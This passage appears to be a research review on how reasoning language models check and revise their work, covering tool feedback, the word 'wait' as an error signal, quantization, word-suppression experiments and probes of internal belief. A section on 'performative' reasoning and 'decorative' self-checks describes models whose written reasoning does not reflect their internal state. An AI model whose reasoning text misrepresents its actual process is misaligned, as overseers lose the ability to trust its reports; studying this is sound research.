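The share of errors flagged, 61.43%, also covers only the first round of checking, up to the agent's first repair. GPT-5.5's first round led to repairs on about 19% of tasks, but its accuracy rose by 29 points between the first solution and the last. At least ten of those points must have come from errors that the first round missed, so agents that keep working catch a larger share of errors than 61.43%.

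Running code gives a model information that it can't get by rereading its trace. When a model rereads a mistaken step, it judges the step with the same understanding that produced it. A compiler's output doesn't depend on what the model believes about the code.

Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The agent wrote a full proof but misapplied an assumption in one step. Coq rejected that line and displayed the two expressions it couldn't match. The agent used the message to identify the mistake, replaced the step, and ran Coq again. This time Coq accepted the proof.

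Coq checks the whole proof, but most checks cover only what the agent thinks to test. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it may write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and a wrong solution will pass. This helps explain why failed checks were so much more reliable than passed ones. The error message shows only that something is wrong and roughly where, so the agent still has to find a repair.

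Training improved both checking and repair. Luo and colleagues had a smaller agent produce a complete solution, then had a stronger one check it and fix any errors. They then trained the smaller agent only on the stronger one's part. This raised the accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models by 9.7 to 16.9 points, while training on the stronger agent's complete runs raised it by 1.1 to 8.6 points. Slightly more than half of the average gain came after the first solution, and the rest came from better first solutions.

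Kang and colleagues found no clear benefit from training on examples of repair, but their models learned to copy the whole trace, including the mistake. In this study, the smaller agent saw its own mistake as context and learned only the response to it. It could also run its work for feedback, so the difference in results may come from the training method, the feedback, or both. After training, fewer than 2% of tasks went from a correct first solution to an incorrect final one in each of the three models.

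## Is "wait" a sign of a detected error or a habit?

It can be both. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in a model's work and found that "wait" followed 73.7% of the faulty passages but only 25.4% of the correct ones, so the word is evidence of an error. But a capable model takes many more correct steps than faulty ones, so most of the "wait"s in an ordinary trace probably follow correct work.

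### Where the word comes from

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent. Reports described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. If rewarding right answers had been enough alone to produce the word, that would suggest that the word helps models find them. Kou and colleagues tested this by counting "wait" in 120 models' answers to MATH-500 problems and, where they could, comparing models before and after training.

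In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one trained only to predict text) that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models still wrote the word less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% accuracy to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of its gain came from learning a prompt format that the base model handled badly. The exception wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens and started from the base version of Qwen3-4B, whose pretraining data may have included reasoning traces.

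Of 14 models that did not use "wait" before they were trained to imitate reasoning traces, 13 adopted it, and the median rate was 3.5 uses per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

The developers of OLMo-3 released versions of the model from every stage of training, so we can see when it started using "wait" often. The word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, so in this case it increased the use of a word the model had already learned from its training text. But when Kou and colleagues applied their own version of reinforcement learning to the same base model, the rate fell by about a fifth over 400 steps.

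They also trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait," so that it would use the word. The model then wrote "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word didn't appear in about three million tokens. At first, nearly half of the model's responses hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed the word just by favoring short responses. But the word disappeared almost as completely under a longer limit.

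In this experiment, the traces that taught the model to write "wait" were short and already correct, so the word didn't lead to corrections. There was therefore little reason for it to persist through reinforcement learning. A "wait" that sometimes leads to a correction might persist, as it did in OLMo-3.

A model that often writes "wait" has usually picked the word up from training text, so a high count doesn't show that it has learned to catch errors. But the model can also learn from the same reasoning traces when to use the word, so the word's origin doesn't show how the model uses it.

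### Does "wait" follow errors?

The planted-error test, described earlier, compares how often a model hesitates after a faulty step and after the correct version of the same step. With the invented problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the two versions might end like this:

> Correct: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.
>
> Faulty: 33 + 20 − 6 = 57.

A "wait" after 57 is a hit, and a "wait" after 47 is a false alarm. The sensitivity, d′, is the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after conversion by z. Signal detection theory also uses the two rates to calculate a criterion, c, which describes how much evidence of an error the model needs before it writes the word:

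c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The model hesitates more often when its criterion is lower, whether or not there is an error.

For OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, z(0.737) is about 0.63 and z(0.254) is about −0.66. The sensitivity is their difference, 1.29. Their sum is close to zero, so the criterion is about 0.01.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct work | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
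|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The criterion fell, so the model hesitated more readily in general. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate would have been about 54% at a false-alarm rate of 25.4%. It was 73.7%, so the model also got better at telling faulty work from correct work.

Before their main run, Kou and colleagues registered the hypothesis that "wait" would lose its link to errors, as words in human languages lose meaning with heavy use. The word did show some signs of wear, as the comma after it often disappeared and the average sentence beginning with it shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. But its link to errors grew stronger, and this result is more convincing because the researchers had predicted the opposite.

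The improvement may be specific to this kind of training. In two other OLMo-3 models, which were first trained on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning changed the sensitivity of hesitation words much less (from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other). Hesitation words in those models already distinguished errors from correct work to a similar degree before reinforcement learning.

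All these figures come from planted arithmetic errors. A model probably catches these more easily than its own mistakes, so the hit rate in ordinary traces is probably lower than 73.7%.

Hesitation does correlate with failure in natural traces. Lee and colleagues analyzed 960 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model at AIME problems. Explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. Wrong traces also contained more repeated calculations and more remarks such as "can't be right" than right traces of similar length.

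The comparison doesn't show whether the hesitation or the error came first. A model may hesitate because it has detected a mistake, but repeatedly switching approaches may also lead it to abandon a correct solution. Hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the wrong answers, and matching traces by length only partly corrects for difficulty.

### Why most "wait"s interrupt correct work

The share of "wait"s that follow an error depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model takes 1,000 steps and 5% of them contain an error. At the rates for OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, "wait" follows about 37 of the 50 faulty steps and about 241 of the 950 correct ones. So about 37 of the 278 "wait"s, or 13%, follow an error.

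| Steps that contain an error | "Wait"s that follow an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 49% |

At least a quarter of the steps would have to be wrong for half of the "wait"s to follow an error. The shares in the table are too high if "wait" follows natural errors less often than planted ones.

When 5% of steps are wrong, "wait" is still informative. A step followed by "wait" has a 13% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for other steps. Most steps followed by "wait" are still correct because errors are rare, just as even a good screening test for a rare disease gives mostly false positives.

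The two explanations of reflection are therefore compatible. The model expresses doubt more often after errors, as verification predicts, but it also expresses a lot of doubt about correct work, as learned hedging predicts. Someone who reads a single trace will mostly see needless doubt and may wrongly conclude that this model isn't checking anything.

False alarms also accumulate. If each correct step has a 25.4% chance of a "wait" and the chances are independent, a run of five correct steps has a 77% chance of at least one. A model that has reached the right answer and restates it several times is therefore likely to question it. It usually keeps the same answer, as the counts of written answers showed, but each time it could switch to a wrong one.

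Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern even if nothing in the reward favors needless doubt. The usual method gives every token in a successful trace the same credit. If a trace reaches the right answer after six "wait"s, only one of which led to a correction, training makes all six more likely. Kou and colleagues say that training reinforces the link from the word to a useful next move, not the link from an error to the word.

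Lee and colleagues tried to assign credit more precisely by dividing each trace at its written answers. Their training method rewards a stretch of reasoning that leads to a right answer and penalizes one that leads to a wrong answer, even within the same trace. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.95% to 57.48% with one standard form of reinforcement learning and from 58.13% to 59.45% with another. Correct traces also contained about twice as many contradictions that the model later resolved (0.92 per trace, compared with 0.47 under the first standard method). The accuracy gains are small, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points in the second comparison, so this only modestly supports the idea that shared credit causes much of the needless doubt.

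### Does one "wait" lead to another?

Some uses of "wait" seem to be prompted by an earlier "wait" rather than by the work itself. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) inserted the word once into a small model's trace and found that the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold over the next 20 positions, though it may still have been low if it started very low. But in OLMo-3, doubled openings such as "Wait, wait" grew from 118 to 213 of every 1,000 uses during reinforcement learning, which also looks like a self-reinforcing habit.

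Inserting "wait" might also push a model to rework a correct step. Kou and colleagues placed either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after correct steps in 300 passages. According to a judge model, OLMo-3 then revised the step in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the base model. The judge found that a correct value became wrong in only about 0.3% of cases.

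But these figures are unreliable. When human experts labeled 40 of the passages, they found that the judge caught only 27% of the revisions. A second judge model put the difference between "Wait," and "Next," at about 6 points instead of 15. A program that looked for changed values found no difference, but nine out of ten of the changes it flagged weren't real. The researchers call the test inconclusive. It gives some reason to think that "Wait" makes a model rework correct steps, but it can't show how often the rework makes them wrong.

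### Hesitation in quantized models

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, for example using 3 bits per weight instead of 16. The rounding slightly disturbs every calculation. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found that heavy quantization made reasoning models less accurate and their traces longer. In the worst case, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 85.6% to 47.0% on MATH-500, and its average trace grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

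The researchers then used GPT-5 to sort the wrong responses by type of error. They instructed it to label a response as overthinking if the right answer appeared anywhere in the trace but the model didn't commit to it. On a sample, GPT-5's labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. The table compares the original model with versions made by three quantization methods.

| Version of the model | Wrong responses | Right answer had appeared | Share of wrong responses | Share of all 500 questions |
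|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 19 | 26% | 3.8% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 142 | 39 | 27% | 7.8% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 168 | 64 | 38% | 12.8% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 265 | 139 | 52% | 27.8% |

The 3.8% for the original model is close to the 3.4% of traces in which Zhou, Rong and Lin found lost answers with the same model, although they forced answers instead of asking a judge. GPTQ doubled the number of both lost answers and wrong responses, so lost answers made up about the same share of wrong responses as before. Only the other two methods raised that share. GPTQ seems to have made every kind of failure more common.

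Many of these cases may be traces that never finished, rather than correct-to-incorrect flips. One problem asks for the largest eight-digit number in base 2, written in base 10. The original model answered 255 in 1,124 tokens. The AWQ version also worked out 255, but then it tried other readings of "eight-digit", including base-10 numbers made of zeros and ones, and never gave a final answer. Lotfi and colleagues don't report how many of the 139 cases ended this way, but the average length of 23,400 tokens suggests that many did. The 52% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures in which a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

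The increase is also much smaller in larger models. AWQ lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 93.2% to 91.2%. The counts of lost answers come from the smallest model, which quantization damaged most.

To find out where quantization changes a model's behavior, the researchers gave the original and AWQ versions the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

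D = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, q(v) is the quantized model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average was largest where the quantized model went on to write words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest where it wrote digits and mathematical symbols. It was also much larger where the original model was already unsure what to write next (a rank correlation of 0.92).

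Rounding is more likely to make a model write "wait" when the model is uncertain about the next token. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that only "wait" and "so" are possible and that rounding adds 1 to the score for "wait". If the two scores were equal before rounding, the probability of "wait" rises from 50% to 73%. If "wait" was 4 behind, its probability rises only from 1.8% to 4.7%. Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at uncertain points as at other points, so rounding has more chances to make the model write one there.

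This is good evidence that some hesitation is unrelated to errors. Both versions receive the same text, so when rounding alone makes a model write "wait", the word doesn't reflect any new evidence of a mistake. However, the divergence measure doesn't show whether rounding added a "wait" or removed one that the original model would have written. Quantized models probably also make more mistakes, so some of their extra hesitation in full traces may be justified.

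### What happens when a model can't write "wait"?

If most hesitation is needless, preventing it might save text and protect right answers, but it would also prevent the checks that catch errors. In the example with 1,000 steps, a complete ban would remove 241 needless interruptions and 37 justified ones. If half of the justified ones lead to a repair, the ban would leave about 18 more errors in place. It would reduce errors overall only if more than 7.6% of the needless interruptions had turned correct work wrong. Models seldom change right answers that often when they recheck them, so a ban that stopped all checking should usually lower accuracy.

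In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing 17 words, including "wait", "but", "however", "check" and "maybe". They chose the words that appeared most often in 32 runs of QwQ-32B. The table gives accuracy before and after the ban, averaged over five runs.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Traces shorter by |
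|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, for an average gain of about 1.2 points. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so every AIME change is about one problem or less. The gains may come partly from traces that would otherwise have run past the 32,768-token limit and been counted as wrong.

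The ban hurt accuracy more when models reasoned about images, lowering it in all eight comparisons by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Accuracy fell most for Kimi-VL on the EMMA-mini benchmark, where its traces also shrank the most (by 60%). The original model answered only about 35% of those questions correctly, so there were many errors for a check to catch.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning trains models to reflect at too low a threshold and that the ban raises that threshold. In signal detection terms, the ban raises the criterion but does not change sensitivity. This account fits OLMo-3, whose criterion fell during reinforcement learning. It would also explain why the ban does more harm on harder questions, where a larger share of the interruptions is justified.

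But the models still checked their work without the words. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded one solution of an equation because it didn't satisfy the original problem. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, also found that models verified and revised their work without the usual words for it. The checking is therefore partly separate from the words. When Long and colleagues suppressed the rechecks themselves, average accuracy fell, which is closer to what we would expect from a ban on checking.

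*ReflCtrl* (2025) also targeted the behavior instead of the words, by shifting a model's internal activations away from a pattern associated with reflection. On GSM8K, this removed 75% to 85% of the text in reflective steps and 34% to 44% of the other text. But the paper identified reflective steps by keyword, so the drop in reflective text could mean that the model checked less or that it checked in different words.

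### Are hesitation words special?

Banning any set of common words might shorten traces or change accuracy, so studies that suppress hesitation words should also test the effect of suppressing other words. Lotfi and colleagues made 50 hesitation words less likely by subtracting a fixed penalty from their logits. If "wait" had a 50% probability and the rest was on words without a penalty, a penalty of 1 would lower it to 27%, and a penalty of 4, the strongest they tried, would lower it to 1.8%.

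For the AWQ version of the smallest model, the penalty reduced lost answers on MATH-500 by 58%, from 139 to 58. Wrong responses fell from 265 to 194. Failures of other kinds rose by only 10, so most of the lost answers that were eliminated became right answers rather than other kinds of failure. For the FlatQuant version, lost answers fell from 64 to 34. On GSM8K, the total for the three quantized versions fell by 31%, from 344 to 237.

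The unquantized models also gained 0.8 to 3.4 points of accuracy on average across five benchmarks, and their traces became 6% to 10% shorter. The accuracy gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried eight penalties for each model and reported the one with the best accuracy on the test questions.

Penalizing 50 random words had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison. The random list includes "goalie", "Emoji" and "preseason", which a model would hardly ever write in a mathematics solution, so penalizing them can't change much, whatever the role of hesitation words. Penalizing a third list, made up of the tokens that quantization affected least, lengthened traces by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%. That list includes digits, the marker that closes the reasoning and the command that puts a box around the answer, so penalizing it naturally makes it harder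 for a model to finish.

Making hesitation words more likely lengthened traces by as much as 445% and lowered accuracy by as much as 34% at the strongest settings, while boosting the random words again did little. Frequent hesitation can therefore cause failures, at least when researchers force it well beyond its usual level.

Yu and colleagues used a better control. They blocked 35 words that often open reflective sentences, then repeated the test blocking the same number of random words, and again blocking words about as common in the traces as the original 35. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

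| Benchmark | No words blocked | Reflection words blocked | Equally common words blocked | Random words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% | 88.8% |

Accuracy was 1.1 to 2.9 points higher when reflection words were blocked than when equally common words were, so the model depended less on reflection words. But on BIG-Bench Hard, about half of the gain from blocking reflection words also appeared when the researchers blocked ordinary words, so that half had nothing to do with reflection. On GSM8K, blocking reflection words lowered accuracy.

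Blocking reflection words lowered the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on both mathematics benchmarks, from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME and from 78.6% to 75.6% on GSM8K. On AIME, blocking other equally common words hurt accuracy about as much, lowering it to 10.0%.

A limit of 4,096 tokens makes even these results hard to interpret. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 12,700 tokens on AIME problems, so the limit must have cut off many of its traces before they reached an answer. If blocking words shortens traces, more of them will finish within the limit, and accuracy can rise even if the model abandons correct answers as often as before. The smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten options, which also suggests that it often gave no answer.

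Studies disagree on whether models can do without words such as "wait". Kou and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues (2025) in which suppressing these words lowered accuracy, and conclude that deleting a word can't by itself show what the word does.

### Can a rule pick out the needless ones?

Blocking only needless "wait"s would avoid the trade-off. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reflections that merely confirm earlier work tend to start with words the model had given a low probability. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output and maintained performance. Necessary reflections could still start with other, more probable words.

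*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this. In one trace, two early "wait"s were more probable than the average token, and one of them revealed that the model had misread something. Two later ones were very improbable. After the last, the model rechecked a step it had already confirmed, using about 700 tokens. A single trace can't show how general the pattern is, and the late "wait"s might have been needless just because they came after the work was done.

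Kou and colleagues tested a related rule on four models. It blocked hesitation words after steps where the model was confident about what to write next, but it didn't meet the success criteria they had set in advance.

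## Does the model change its mind when it says it is reconsidering?

The model sometimes changes its mind when it says it is reconsidering, but saying so is weak evidence of a change. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to say it was reconsidering when its internal preference among the answers had recently shifted by a large amount. On harder science questions, Boppana and colleagues found no such link.

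### Reading a belief without reading the words

A model's "belief" here means the answer that researchers can predict from its internal state, regardless of what it is writing. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on activations from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B as the models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux. Each probe learned to predict the final choice from the activations up to a random point in the text. On a new trace, it gives a probability for each option at every point.

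The results depend heavily on the kind of probe. A linear probe, which reads one token at a time, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice only 31.9% of the time. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token, reached 88.0%. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, so the successful probe wasn't just solving the questions itself. With only the linear probe, the researchers might have concluded that the model had no settled belief for most of the trace, so when a probe finds no belief, or no change in one, it may have missed it.

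### When reasoning is a performance

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it. The term describes a mismatch between the model's text and its activations and doesn't imply an intention to mislead.

To measure the mismatch, they compared the probe with the second model, which guesses the answer from the text alone. If the answer can be predicted early from the activations but only gradually from the text, the second model's accuracy climbs much faster than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was partly performative even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

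In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to identify a term from history. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Most of the text after the probe becomes confident could be cut with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux questions once the probe reached 95% confidence, and took the probe's choice as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 80% fewer tokens.

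However, an answer can be predictable before the model has finished reasoning. The probe learned to predict the final answer, so it can assign a high probability to the model's first answer because a later check will confirm it. That check may still be worthwhile, just as a person who is 95% sure of a sum may have good reason to add it up again.

### Do voiced doubts accompany shifts in belief?

A second language model labeled each step of the traces as backtracking, a sudden realization, a reconsideration or none of these. Boppana and colleagues then separated the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout from the rest. The table shows how often the three kinds of turning point occurred on MMLU-Redux.

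| Model | Traces confident throughout | Turning points per 100 steps in those traces | Turning points per 100 steps in other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Combined with the overall rates of 3.8 and 8.9 per 100 steps, the table implies that about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's turning points and 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's came in traces where confidence never dropped below 90%. The other traces didn't all contain large shifts either, since a trace that stayed at 85% throughout would be among them. The confident traces probably also came from easier questions, which could explain some of the difference in how often the models expressed doubt.

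The researchers also checked whether the model said it was reconsidering within ten steps after a shift, which they defined as a 20% change in the leading option's probability from one step to the next. On MMLU-Redux, GPT-OSS-120B did so after 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. So the model often said it was reconsidering when the probe had detected no large change.

DeepSeek-R1 said it was reconsidering more often after shifts, but shifts were hardly more common after it said so. This suggests that it tended to announce a change that had already happened. For GPT-OSS-120B, however, turning points also seemed to come before shifts. The pattern for both models also changed substantially with the sizes of the window and the shift, so the order of events is uncertain.

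On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were no more common after shifts, and GPT-OSS-120B's were less common. This may be partly because the researchers used probes trained on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, those probes predicted the final choice only 67.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, so they could easily have missed real shifts or registered false ones.

In some traces, the model's words and belief do change together. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what "print tuple[0]" would output in Python 3. It at first favored the correct Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model noted how Python 3 differs. The probe's prediction then changed to "None of the above", which was the right answer and the one the model gave.

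### "Wait" before and after the jump

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the right answer, which shows whether a shift was an improvement. A probe for the model's final choice doesn't show this. They cut each reasoning trace at successive points, prompted the model for an answer at each one, and multiplied the probabilities it gave to the right answer's digits. If the right answer is 47, and the model gives 4 a probability of 90% and then 7 a probability of 80%, the answer's probability is 72%.

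This probability often rose suddenly. The researchers located the jump at the point where the average of the next four readings most exceeded the average of the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and a "wait" after it a recall. A rethink tended to open a new line of thought, as in "Wait, but actually", while a recall more often introduced a double-check.

R1-32B and s1.1-32B are built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, but R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 reasoning traces. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s that signaled rethinking, but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points within the next 384 tokens. s1.1-32B seems to have learned from its small training set to write "wait" more than it learned when to write it.

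The division into rethinks and recalls exaggerates the difference between them. Because the jump is by definition the largest rise in the trace, no "wait" after it can be followed by an equally large rise. A recall "wait" can also introduce a sound check, which would leave the probability of a right answer high. The important event for lost answers is a fall in that probability after a recall "wait", but Hwang and colleagues measured rises.

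Tracking only the right answer also leaves out which answer replaces it. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked every answer by going through each trace and, every 16 tokens, having the model finish it 16 times from that point. The most frequent result is the answer the model is most likely to end with from there. They call a failure an escape if the right answer leads at the start but not at the end, and a failed rescue if it takes the lead only partway through and then loses it. Both are lost answers, but this method counts an answer as held only if it was the most likely outcome of further reasoning, so a forced answer that the model would soon have dropped doesn't count.

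Even with sixteen continuations per reading, chance can produce apparent changes of mind. If two answers are equally likely and nothing changes between two readings, the lead will still pass outright from one answer to the other about 32% of the time.

Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, the most accurate model-benchmark pairs switched leading answers less often than average and settled earlier. This doesn't show that switching hurts accuracy, because a more capable model needs to switch less often. The rate of switching also varied more between traces from the same model and benchmark than between models, though some of that variation is sampling noise. Most of the models weren't reasoning models, and traces were limited to 600 tokens, which left little room for long reflection.

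### Do changes of strategy raise accuracy?

In principle, a model could switch to a better method when it has a real doubt. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such switches in more than a million traces in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way. They saved the model at regular intervals and ran each saved version on every test problem eight times at each of four levels of sampling randomness. They also trained two larger models on mathematics.

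GPT-4o then judged whether each trace with an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "actually", contained a change of strategy. This missed any changes the model made without a cue. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority view of human readers (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Only 6.31% of all traces contained a change of strategy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57% of traces with a change and 16.44% of those without one. These two accuracy figures combine three very different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the changes of strategy themselves.

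| Task | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. Most of the overall gap therefore reflects which tasks the changes occurred in.

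Mathematics gives better evidence. Attempts in which the model changed strategy were 18 points less accurate than those in which it didn't, but only 8.3 points less accurate when compared with attempts at the same problem. So more than half of the gap arose because the model changed strategy more often on harder problems. The remaining 8.3 points could mean that changing strategy does harm, or that the model changes strategy in attempts that are already going badly. On crosswords, the same-problem comparison slightly favored attempts with a change, though the difference could be chance. Another table in the paper shows crossword attempts with a change doing worse, so the direction of the difference is unclear.

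The rarity of these changes may not carry over to models that write "wait" dozens of times per trace. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seldom produces the word in models that haven't already been exposed to reasoning traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but their results for it are hard to rely on. It scored only about 54% on MATH-500, where it normally scores above 90%, and they report its rate of strategy changes as 5.0% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

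### Triggering a second look when the model is uncertain

Spontaneous changes of strategy weren't helpful even when the model was uncertain, though the accuracy gap was smaller. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a spontaneous change of strategy were 7.4 points less accurate than the others. In the remaining four fifths, they were 22.9 points less accurate.

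The researchers then triggered reconsideration themselves by asking again after the model finished a response and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6% across all traces, and rose more in the most uncertain fifth. On crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points.

In mathematics, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. That was about 23% of the answers in each group, and accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would lose accuracy.

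The second attempt corrected more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones, so it did better than sampling a new answer would have, though the extra work may have helped more than the cue. The result is also weak evidence about a "wait" in the middle of a trace, because the cue came after a finished response.

### Does a self-check affect the answer?

If a probe's reading of the model's answer stays the same during a self-check, that doesn't show whether the check was real, because a real check of a correct answer would also leave it unchanged. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* by changing the reasoning text and observing whether the answer changed too.

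Suppose that, in the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the model follows its correct answer of 47 with "Wait, let me recount. 53 − 6 = 47." If researchers change the numbers in this check and force an answer, the model will probably still answer 47, because the earlier calculation is enough. But the check might also be enough on its own. To test that, researchers need to corrupt the earlier calculation, leave the check intact and see whether the model still answers 47.

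Zhao and colleagues combine the two tests in a single score. Let y be the model's original answer, C the earlier steps, s the step under test, and C′ and s′ the versions with altered numbers. Then

score = ½ × ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier work is intact, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier work is corrupted. Suppose the answer 47 has a probability of 99% with the earlier work intact, whether or not the check is altered. With the earlier work corrupted, its probability is 70% with the intact check and 10% with the altered one. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0 + 0.60) = 0.30. A test that used only the first difference would give this useful check a score of zero.

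The researchers ran the test on math problems with three open reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, shifting the numbers in each step by 1 to 3. Most steps had little effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

About 12% of that model's self-checks scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron. Before one of these low-scoring checks, the model had already calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculated the same expression with more decimal places. The check contained everything needed to reach 4.14, but altering it hardly changed the probability of that answer.

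The other 88% and 79% of checks may also have had little effect. A score of 0.005 means the answer's probability changed by an average of half a percentage point, so a higher cutoff would classify more checks as decorative, the researchers' term for steps with almost no effect.

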